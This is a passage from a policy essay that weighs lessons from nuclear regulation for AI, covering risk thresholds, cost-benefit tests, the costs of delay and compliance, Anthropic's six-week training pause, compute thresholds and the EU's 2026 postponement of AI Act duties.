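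A duty to reduce risk can stop without a floor, because ALARP already limits what a company must spend. But applying either that limit or a floor requires an estimate of the risk. If a government announced that a 1 in 1 million chance of catastrophe was low enough, no developer of a highly capable model could show that it had reached that level. The warning that an open-ended duty could keep tightening for AI is therefore correct, but mainly because nobody can measure the risk well.

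### The argument that nobody could call a rule excessive

Defenders of regulation can draw the opposite conclusion. Critics could show that the air filters in Hitachi-GE's reactor were disproportionate because they knew the radiation dose and roughly how much harm it would do. Critics of a safeguard against an AI catastrophe have no such figures. If nobody can show that AI rules are excessive, the prediction that they will be is much weaker.

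The filter calculation didn't use a tolerability limit, however. A limit is instead meant to rule out any activity that is too dangerous whatever its benefits. HSE points out that cost-benefit analysis alone sets no upper bound on risk. Without a limit, strict rules are therefore harder to defend as well as harder to attack. A developer who promised large enough benefits could justify almost any danger, and the regulator could not point to a number that the developer had exceeded.

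Officials could still show that some AI rules were excessive. The duplicate licence at Winfrith was wasteful however dangerous the asbestos was, and an AI rule that made two agencies run the same test would be wasteful too. Officials can also compare two safeguards that do the same job and choose the cheaper one without knowing the total risk. For cyberattacks, rough estimates may soon be good enough to identify rules that cost far more than they save.

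When the risk is unknown, the effect of regulation depends largely on who has the burden of proof. If developers must show that a model is safe enough, uncertainty counts against them and the rules can keep tightening, as the warning predicts. Uncertainty favors developers when the government has to show that a safeguard is worth its cost. Current laws let developers choose their own criteria, so for now the lack of set levels of tolerable risk mostly gives them more freedom.

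### Thresholds that came decades late

The comparison may be unfair to AI, because nuclear power didn't begin with these figures either. Britain's first nuclear power station, Calder Hall, opened in 1956. HSE records that the regulator published its first assessment principles for reactors in 1979, and that the tolerability document followed nine years later. The engineers who designed the first stations had no method for calculating the risk of plant failure, so they made the equipment very strong and added layers of protection where they thought a part might fail. Behrens and Özcan find similar delays elsewhere, which often ended only after an accident. The United States, for example, introduced safety guidelines for its federal dams in 1978, after several had failed.

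AI may therefore lack thresholds partly because it is new, and regulators can evidently work without them for a long time. That is only mildly reassuring about cost, since American reactors became so expensive while regulators had no thresholds. It isn't very reassuring about safety either, because AI models are spreading much faster than reactors did.

The nuclear figures were also social choices. HSE compared reactors with mines and roads, rounded the results, and left the final judgement to Parliament and the public. Only 24 organisations and individuals commented on the first version (Hansard, 1988). The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, then agreed that the proposed levels should be tolerable, provided strict regulation continued. A government could choose a limit for AI in the same way, without waiting for scientists to agree on how likely a catastrophe is.

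But by the time Britain chose its figures, engineers already had dose records and probabilistic risk assessment. A government that set a limit for AI today would do so before anyone could check most models against it. It would probably have to revise the number as evidence arrived, as Britain did when it cut the dose limit for workers from 50 to 20 millisieverts because of new estimates of the harm from radiation.

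## How AI differs from reactors in its worst case and its economics

The warning's last premise is that AI is similar enough to nuclear power for the lesson to apply. One reason to doubt this is that AI might be able to do far more damage than any reactor, which would justify more expensive precautions. Another is that AI companies might cope with added costs much better than electric utilities did.

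### Never betting everything

In 2023 Scott Alexander answered Aaronson's essay. He argued that developing a technology that could destroy the world meant staking everything on one bet, which a careful gambler never does, however good the odds. He did agree that opposing nuclear power had been a mistake, and he mentioned housing as a similar case, in which reviews meant to prevent harm had made homes scarce and expensive. He also thought new technology is usually a great bet, even though some inventions turn out badly.

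His reasoning uses the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of your money to stake when you can repeat a favourable bet many times. If a bet doubles the stake with probability p and otherwise loses it, the best share to stake is 2p − 1. With a 75% chance of winning, that is

2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5,

or half. After ten rounds, a gambler who started with $100 would have:

| Share staked each round | Average result | Median result | Chance of ending with nothing |
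|---|---|---|---|
| Half | $931 | $641 | 0% |
| Three-quarters | $2,416 | $550 | 0% |
| Everything | $5,767 | $0 | 94.4% |

Staking everything each time gives the highest average, but all of it comes from the roughly 5.6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of winning ten times in a row and ending up with $102,400. Someone who stakes half each time can recover from several losses, and in the long run their money grows by about 14% a round.

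A country can recover from a reactor accident. Fukushima may cost Japan as much as $750 billion, but Japan is still rich and can decide what to do about its other reactors. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Alexander could therefore accept everything Aaronson said about nuclear power and still want strict rules for AI.

Taken literally, though, the Kelly criterion treats losing everything as infinitely bad, so it rejects any bet with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of total loss. That is too strict, because physicists would have to cancel any experiment that someone imagined could destroy the universe. The formula is a good reason to fear extinction more than a series of smaller losses, but regulators can't use it to decide how small a chance of extinction is acceptable.

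Some of Alexander's readers objected that few AI systems put everything at risk. Developers released a chess program, an image generator and a chatbot as separate bets, and could see how each turned out before making the next. Betting by the Kelly criterion is similar, since a gambler who stakes a fixed share of their money bets more after winning and less after losing. On this view, Alexander's argument applies only to systems that could plausibly cause a catastrophe on that scale, and is no reason to oppose looser rules for the rest. But small risks add up if developers keep taking them. If each new generation of models had a 1% chance of causing extinction, the chance over 20 generations would be about 18%.

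### The price of waiting

Refusing a technology also carries risk, because people may die from problems it would have solved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper on when to build AI far more capable than humans. He compares the decision to that of a patient with heart disease considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligent AI could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

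In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, unless it kills everyone at once. If x is the chance that it does, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success raised the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

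This model only compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. When Bostrom also lets developers wait while safety research reduces the danger, the best delay is usually between zero and a few years. He counts only people already alive, which leaves out the loss of future generations, the main reason many philosophers consider extinction so much worse than other disasters. Waiting leaves people exposed to threats other than AI, which Bostrom expects to grow as other powerful technologies emerge. McAleese (2022) notes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to reduce the total risk of catastrophe if AI is more dangerous than the other threats it could help prevent, such as engineered diseases, and tends to increase it otherwise.

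In the discussion below Tabarrok's essay, the researchers Matthew Barnett and Daniel Kokotajlo tried to estimate how much delaying AI by a year would help. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, thought a one-year pause just as companies reached human-level AI would raise the chance of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points. Barnett doubted that any policy could raise it that much, because he put the total chance of disaster at not much more than 10%.

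Barnett proposed a way to weigh the harms of delaying AI against the benefits. Before the pandemic, about 0.7% of the world's population died each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent all those deaths, each year of delay adds about 0.7 percentage points to the chance that someone now alive will die. A one-year pause is therefore worthwhile for people now alive only if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. Kokotajlo accepted this threshold for anyone who cares mostly about people now alive.

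Kokotajlo's own estimate is about 14 times what Barnett's test requires. To pass, a year of extra safety work would have to remove 7% of the risk for someone who puts it at 10%, or 70% for someone who puts it at 1%. The required reduction would also be smaller if AI did less for human health. If AI would eventually prevent only half of all deaths, the pause would need to lower the risk by 0.35 percentage points.

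Barnett thought a pause could plausibly pass the test, but he was sceptical of people's explanations of how it would make AI safer. He and Kokotajlo therefore agreed about the arithmetic and disagreed mostly about how dangerous AI is and what researchers would achieve with an extra year, neither of which anyone can yet measure.

Barnett's test is the closest counterpart in AI to the count of coal-smoke deaths made by critics of nuclear regulation. Its result depends heavily on the kind of rule. A safety test that delays advanced AI by a week would need to lower the risk by only about 0.013 percentage points, and a rule that only requires a company to publish its safety plans might cause no delay.

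### How an industry becomes unaffordable

Ulrik Horn questioned the economic half of the comparison in an online discussion among effective altruists. He had often heard people cite nuclear power as a warning about AI and tried to write out how the same history would unfold. In his scenario, governments would keep changing the rules, forcing companies to stop large training runs partway through. AI would become too expensive to compete with human workers and never take off. Even if governments later removed the rules, the industry couldn't restart, because skilled workers would have left and nobody would remember how to build language models cheaply.

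Horn found this hard to believe because he thought what a nuclear industry can build depends much more on what it has built recently. He conceded that he didn't know how much each setback had contributed to the decline of nuclear power. Another participant insisted that over-regulation had played a huge part. That may be true without making the sequence any more likely for AI.

| | American reactors | Frontier AI models |
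|---|---|---|
| Time to build | Eight to eleven years in the 1970s | Usually months |
| Effect of a new rule partway through | Builders may have to tear out finished work | Developers can often resume from a saved copy |
| Main substitutes | Coal and gas plants | Human workers, older models and foreign models |
| Can the work move abroad? | No | Largely |
| Skills after a halt | Faded over about 30 years | Would survive a short halt |

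Construction time matters because a reactor that takes ten years to build is likely to face several rule changes, and its owner pays interest throughout. A model that takes a few months to train will face fewer changes, and the developer can often comply by adding a safeguard to the finished model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers. A rule about training data would be more disruptive, since a developer can't easily remove information that a model has learned and might have to retrain it from the start. Retraining would be similar to tearing out a reactor's concrete, although the developer would lose months rather than years.

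Coal and gas plants produced the same electricity as reactors, so utilities could stop ordering reactors without their customers noticing. Human workers are a much weaker substitute for AI. If a model does a job for a twentieth of a worker's wage, doubling its price still leaves it at a tenth of that wage. A rival's model is a closer substitute, and it may come from a country with looser rules. Customers can use a foreign model over the internet, while a utility in Ohio can't buy power from a reactor in South Korea.

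Strict rules in one country are therefore more likely to shift business to foreign developers than to make AI unaffordable everywhere. That shift would still hurt the country that wrote the rules, and it could make the world less safe if the foreign developers were less careful. A government can limit the damage by applying its rules to every model sold in its territory, but this doesn't protect its companies' sales abroad.

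Data centres are the part of the AI industry that most resembles nuclear power. They are expensive, can't be moved and lose money while idle, and local opponents can delay them. But their cost depends mostly on rules about land, electricity and water. A safety case for a model would affect data centres only indirectly, by reducing demand for computing.

Horn thought medicine offered better examples of harmful regulation, particularly the limits on human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. In some ways, an approval rule for AI would resemble drug approval more than reactor construction, since the product already exists when the regulator examines it and the main drawback is the wait. So an approval rule could do harm by keeping useful products from people who need them, even if the nuclear comparison fails.

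### What compliance costs

The direct cost of safety rules is small for large developers. Alexander estimates that the rules would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model, or $100–200 million for a model that cost $10 billion. Fortune's October 2026 article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* puts planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, for a total of up to about $740 billion.

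If safety rules added 2% to the four companies' spending, they would cost about $15 billion. This exaggerates the likely cost, since the companies spend much of the money on equipment for serving customers and on businesses other than AI. American reactors, by contrast, nearly quadrupled in cost within eight years. A similar increase would add more than $2 trillion to the four companies' spending, so even ten times Alexander's estimate would be a far smaller increase than the one reactors saw.

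Even with large budgets, companies may not be able to afford every rule. They spend this much because they expect to sell the results, and a rule that kept a model off the market would remove the income meant to cover that spending.

Delay can also cost more than paperwork, as Krishnan argued. A developer with $50 billion of chips that lose their value evenly over five years loses about $190 million a week. If a review left all the chips idle for six weeks, the loss would be about $1.2 billion, or at least six times the direct cost of compliance in the earlier example. The real loss would be smaller because the developer would use most of the chips for research or for serving customers in the meantime, whereas a half-finished reactor has no other use.

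Many compliance costs are the same whatever a company's size, so they burden small companies more. A team of lawyers and testers that costs $5 million a year takes 0.01% of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, but half of revenue at a company with $10 million.

California's revenue threshold of $500 million avoids most of this. It protects start-ups, though it gives a company just below the threshold a reason to stay below it. It also exempts a small company that builds a dangerous model, and this gap grows as training gets cheaper.

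Rules about how people use AI reach many more small firms. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a supplier would spend €6,000–7,000 to make a typical €170,000 high-risk system comply, plus €3,000–7,500 to have it checked. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants. The total is between 5% and 9% of the price, a much larger share than Alexander expects for frontier models. The warning about cost therefore applies more to small suppliers of high-risk systems than to the companies whose models cause the most concern about catastrophe.

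### A training run that started late

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model for safety work by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he said the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). He said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if the work isn't good enough by January, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

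Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay could use up half of it. But the company set the higher standard before training began, so it didn't have to discard any finished work. Reuters reported that its shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests investors didn't regard the delay as a disaster.

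The delay has much less effect on when powerful AI arrives. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay. By Barnett's test, a three-day delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.006 percentage points.

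Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. The wait is meant to slow a cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can check them. Amodei recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

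Critics of these measures mostly complain that they are too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between training runs. Another pointed out that the company was also moving researchers from model improvement to safety work, which is a sacrifice whatever the timing.

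OpenAI also stopped training for a time in 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach had forced the halt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Neither halt caused anything like the decline that Horn described, but both were short, and each company decided for itself when to stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that slowdowns should be predictable and verifiable across the industry instead of ad hoc. Nuclear history supports his call for predictability, since American builders suffered most from demands they couldn't foresee.

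### Stopping AI without disaster

Jeffrey Heninger accepts that regulation stopped American reactors but draws a hopeful conclusion. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, he imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would not complete any newly started nuclear plants until 2023. Rules made reactors uneconomical while the rest of society carried on, but the listener might expect a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. Heninger thinks the rules probably slowed the country's growth but were far from catastrophic.

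He is answering people who expect a long halt to AI to end in disaster. One is Alexander, who, despite his argument about gambling, put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20% and the chance of death or severe decline within a century without AI at more than 50%. Alexander favoured short, carefully designed pauses over a permanent ban. Barnett thought an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state, because research would move to countries without rules and better methods would eventually let people build powerful AI on ordinary computers.

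Heninger replies that societies have held back other technologies without a police state. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research into geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. Regulators have almost eliminated human challenge trials, which Horn cites to show the harm regulation can do. Only one researcher is known to have edited the genes of human babies, and China arrested him. Heninger admits that the record is mixed, since the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and kept developing them.

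He also doubts that research simply moves elsewhere when one country restricts it. Most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, and such clusters are hard to rebuild. Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research centre, produced the transistor and much else, but its research community broke up after an antitrust case split the company in 1982. This partly answers Horn, because it suggests a long enough halt could destroy skills in computing as well as in reactor construction.

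AI would be easier to regulate than many technologies in one respect, because training the best models takes a lot of specialised hardware, and only one or a few companies in the world can do some of the steps in making that hardware. Heninger concedes that researchers can work on AI remotely and copy finished models easily, but he expects methods to improve much more slowly once money and talent leave the field.

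Nuclear power is a weaker precedent for halting AI than Heninger suggests. Regulation was only one cause of the decline, and no government set out to stop reactors everywhere. France, South Korea and China built dozens while American construction stalled. This didn't undermine American policy, because a reactor in China poses little danger to the United States. But a halt meant to prevent an AI catastrophe would have to cover every country able to build the most dangerous systems. Heninger replies that reactor technology stagnated worldwide, since even the new Chinese designs descend from experiments of the 1960s. However, a country can build many reactors from an old design, and developers might similarly be able to build dangerous AI by using more computing power with existing methods.

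A society that gets by without a technology can also suffer large losses without noticing them. If 50 more American reactors would have replaced coal, not building them led to about 394,000 deaths over 40 years, and hardly anyone noticed. A society that stopped AI might seem just as normal while people died of diseases that AI could have cured.

Most of the pauses Heninger found lasted about 50 years, far longer than the delay Barnett and Kokotajlo discussed. On Bostrom's figure of 40 years of remaining life, most people now alive would die during a pause that long. If AI could have saved them, the pause would pass Barnett's test only if it removed an extinction risk greater than about 50%, well above Alexander's 20%. Someone who also counts future generations could support the pause at a much lower risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever living.

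## How AI rules could be kept in proportion to the risk

Most people in this debate want something between a fifty-year halt and complete freedom for developers. Some have designed rules to control the worst dangers of AI without repeating the mistakes made in regulating reactors. Each design addresses a different one of those mistakes, and most give up some safety to do so.

### Preparing to regulate later

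In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI accept much of the warning from nuclear power. They write that overregulation of nuclear energy arguably did great economic and environmental harm, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died from air pollution that affordable reactors would have prevented. But they point out that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. They expect highly capable AI to have important military uses, so they think governments will eventually have to regulate it, and may do so badly if they start in an emergency.

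Winter and Bullock want the government to avoid heavy rules for now and build up its ability to write good ones. Officials would collect information about the most capable models, test them, protect whistleblowers, help companies guard against theft and hire many more experts. The plan is "radical" because of how much it would spend. Winter and Bullock would fund a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing, because even a 5% chance of making such a large transition safer would be worth the expense. They think the burden on companies would be negligible.

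More expertise might have shortened the argument over Hitachi-GE's fuel pool, but ONR's inspectors were already specialists, and hiring experts doesn't remove an official's incentive to demand too much.

Winter and Bullock discuss a related objection, that regulators given new powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply that most of the powers they propose only let agencies gather information, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They also chose not to recommend wider emergency powers, because a government could use them to punish its critics. The first reply is convincing as long as agencies only collect reports. Supervision is a slower remedy, since Britain took 20 years to reverse the tightening of its radiation dose levels, even though it had elected governments throughout.

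The main risk to safety is that a government may know about a danger and still lack the legal power to stop it. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated event occurs. For example, a law could require developers to protect a model much more strongly against theft if tests show that it can help design a dangerous virus. Developers would know about the requirement before they began training, unlike the builders who had to change half-finished reactors after Three Mile Island. The rule would fail if the tests missed that ability.

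### Disclosure without prior approval

Disclosure rules avoid the delays that made reactors expensive, because a developer that only has to disclose information can release its model without waiting for permission. Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency duties, which require companies to publish information, from reporting duties, which require them to send more sensitive details to an agency. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that, by their account, would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. The government dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

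In July 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* proposed disclosure duties for only the largest developers. They would have to publish their safety frameworks and test results, and the law would forbid them to lie about compliance. The company warned that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because methods for testing models go out of date within months.

Less than a year later, the company had changed its position. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) writes that "transparency alone is not sufficient". It now wants independent evaluators to examine developers' most capable models and read unredacted risk reports. It also wants governments to be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

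In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues against relying on disclosure. It objects that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments. Publishing a weak safety plan exposes the weakness, but someone still has to act on it.

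Anthropic's framework partly answers this complaint. An agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases if a risk assessment or an outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Anthropic also suggests ways to restrain the agency:

- It could have to persuade a court before imposing a penalty.
- It could act only on violations listed in the law, and not on its own assessment of the risk.
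- It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard.

A fixed list of violations would prevent the kind of demand that nuclear companies struggled to predict. But the agency couldn't act on a danger that its own experts had noticed if the evaluators missed it.

Developers can also face unpredictable demands even where no licensing law exists. ARI (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. A developer in that position knows less about what it must do than it would under a strict written standard.

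### Rules for the largest developers only

Anthropic would apply its proposed duties to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (calculations) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In 2025 the company had suggested lighter duties and a revenue threshold of around $100 million.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want the law to regulate large developers as companies, instead of particular models or uses. This avoids a problem Winter and Bullock find in the EU's AI Act, where it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one with its own legal duties.

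A threshold spares small companies the fixed costs of compliance and keeps officials from pursuing trivial risks at those companies. But a small company can still build a dangerous model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but it was so far below the threshold that Winter and Bullock think the bill's definition was obsolete within months.

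Developers can also make a model more capable without much more training. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes several ways to stay below a computing threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models or letting a model use more computing to answer a question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it. It also quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed computing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

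If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, then after two years a developer could match a model just above Anthropic's threshold with a ninth of the computing power. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore argues that the usefulness of training thresholds depends on whether models below them remain harmless.

Regulators can update a threshold faster than legislators can. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, notes that the European Commission can already amend the EU's thresholds, while California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. The center wants an American agency to update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also thinks a capability threshold may become necessary. But an agency that can lower a threshold can regulate more and more companies, so this is another way regulation can grow. Winter and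 Bullock accept this danger and would limit the agency's authority.

A capability threshold also costs more to apply, because someone has to test a model to learn whether the law covers it. As a compromise, regulators could test only models trained with more than a set amount of computing, though they would still miss a dangerous model trained with less.

Company size is easier to measure but even less closely related to danger. In 2026 the EU extended some of its concessions for small businesses to companies with fewer than 750 employees and annual turnover below €150 million. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), by EDRi, a group of European digital rights organisations, objects that companies of that size can still sell surveillance systems.

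### One safeguard under two tests

Even a developer above the threshold needs to know when it has done enough. A numerical risk limit would be the clearest standard, but few developers could yet show that they met one. The alternative is to limit how much they must spend on reducing risk. Under the gross disproportion test, a safety measure is required unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Britain's nuclear review recommended requiring a measure only if its cost is proportionate. The same choice between tests would arise if AI developers had a duty to reduce risk.

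Suppose a developer could pay biologists to check requests that its software flags as possible attempts to make a weapon. The checks would cost $40 million a year and lower the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people by 1 in 10,000. If each death counts as a $10 million loss, the benefit is

1/10,000 × 10,000 × $10 million = $10 million a year.

With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must spend up to $100 million, so it has to hire the biologists. Under a plain proportionality test that compares cost with benefit, it must spend only up to $10 million, so it doesn't. The table shows how the answer changes with the estimated reduction in risk:

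| Reduction in the yearly chance of an attack | Yearly benefit | Required under gross disproportion? | Required under plain proportionality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | $2 million | No | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | Yes | No |
| 1 in 2,000 | $50 million | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, the plain test saves $40 million a year and results in one more expected death. That may be sensible, since $40 million could prevent four deaths if spent on measures that cost $10 million per life saved. But the developer could spend the money on something else.

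Supporters of gross disproportion could argue that the estimate might be ten times too low, and that the factor of 10 allows for this. This argument is more persuasive for AI than for reactor air filters, because engineers can calculate the filters' effect on radiation doses. But the estimate could also be ten times too high, in which case the developer would spend $40 million a year on a benefit worth $1 million.

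### Counting the benefits that a rule prevents

The example so far leaves out what the checks cost the model's users. Suppose they delay 500,000 legitimate researchers, and each loses $50 a year. The total cost rises by $25 million to $65 million, and the safeguard is still compulsory under the gross disproportion test. If each researcher loses $150, the total is $115 million and neither test requires the safeguard. Making the regulator count lost benefits can therefore matter as much as removing the word "grossly".

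Such a duty would correct the incentive that led nuclear regulators to ignore the electricity lost when nobody built a reactor. Winter and Bullock note that the EU's version of the precautionary principle already requires weighing the costs of regulating against the costs of not regulating. The code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to this version. Winter and Bullock reject a stricter version that would ban anything its developer can't prove harmless, because it doesn't account for the harm a ban can do.

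The benefits of AI can be as hard to estimate as its risks. A developer can count the harmless requests that its safeguards refused, but nobody can say how likely a delayed model was to help cure a disease. Companies would supply many of the estimates and profit from high ones. A regulator could require them to publish their assumptions and later compare their forecasts with what happened, but that comparison wouldn't show whether a cure was missed because a model was delayed.

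Some scholars argue that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, so its benefits may be unlimited too. Unlimited benefits are as hard to weigh as unlimited risks, so Winter and Bullock rely on the observation that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. This is weak evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record a technology that killed everyone.

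### Start dates, expiry dates and reviews

A law with an expiry date forces legislators to decide whether they still want it, which would limit the build-up of old rules that Krishnan fears. But the law lapses if legislators do nothing. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. An American AI law could easily lapse because Congress was too divided to renew it, even if the danger had grown.

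The EU takes the opposite approach with some of the Commission's powers to amend the AI Act. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the act, these powers last five years but renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. This keeps the powers from lapsing through neglect, but it does little to remove those that are no longer needed.

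Anthropic proposes a yearly review of which developers the law covers. Under one of its options, emergency orders would expire after a set period unless a court upheld them. Reviews can tighten rules as well as loosen them, as Britain's 2006 update of its dose levels did. A review is more likely to remove unnecessary rules if officials have to justify keeping each one.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) proposes an "automatability trigger", under which a rule would take effect only once AI had made compliance cheap. Its example is a ban on exporting neural networks with certain dangerous abilities. The ban would begin after the Secretary of Commerce found that software could identify such networks for at most $10,000 each, with error rates of at most 1%.

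This would protect companies from a rule that turned out far more expensive than expected. However, even with a 1% error rate, half of the software's warnings could be wrong. If 100 out of 10,000 networks were dangerous, the software would correctly identify 99 of them but also flag 99 harmless ones.

The proposal assumes that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably less dangerous. That may not be true of a specialised model that is good at biology but poor at compliance work. LawAI also admits that a Secretary who opposed the rule could delay it by not making the finding.

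### The EU's postponement

In 2026 the EU loosened its AI rules before some of them had taken effect. Duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. It also replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning.

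The law's reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and member states had not set up the necessary authorities, so keeping the original date risked a large increase in costs. The European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The process took about eight months from the Commission's proposal, whereas Britain's nuclear regulator took 20 years to propose raising its dose levels again.

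The amendment also protects existing products. If a company sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline, it can usually keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. American reactor builders would have benefited from similar protection. But EDRi points out that the exemption rewards companies for rushing products to market before the deadline. It could also discourage them from improving those products later.

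These changes are good evidence that AI rules can be loosened, but they don't show that the EU loosened the right ones. EDRi says the Commission relied heavily on discussions with industry and didn't provide a robust assessment of the effects. It warns that companies can now attack any duty they dislike while governments are still preparing to apply it. In an analysis listed by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2026), two other campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, trace the Commission's proposals to lobbying by large technology companies. These groups favour strict rules, but their complaint points to a real weakness of reviews, which is that companies know what a rule costs them and can pay lobbyists, while the people it protects may not know they need it.

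However, the EU kept the original timetable for duties covering general-purpose models, including the most powerful ones, according to the National Law Review. The postponement is therefore weak evidence about whether governments would relax rules meant to prevent a catastrophe.

The same amendment banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems that can foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. The amendment's preamble treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce misuse. The required level of protection can therefore rise whenever one company invents a better filter, much as the standard of good practice rises in British nuclear regulation. The ban may well be justified despite this, but the amendment shows that one law can loosen some duties while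 setting a rising standard for others.

Postponing a duty is also easier than relaxing one that companies already follow. Britain's nuclear requirements ratcheted up largely through inspectors' expectations, which accumulated over years. When the EU postponed its high-risk duties, no inspector had enforced them yet, and no company could point to a competitor's approved system as the new standard. A better test will come after December 2027, when regulators may find that some of the safeguards they have demanded aren't worth their cost.
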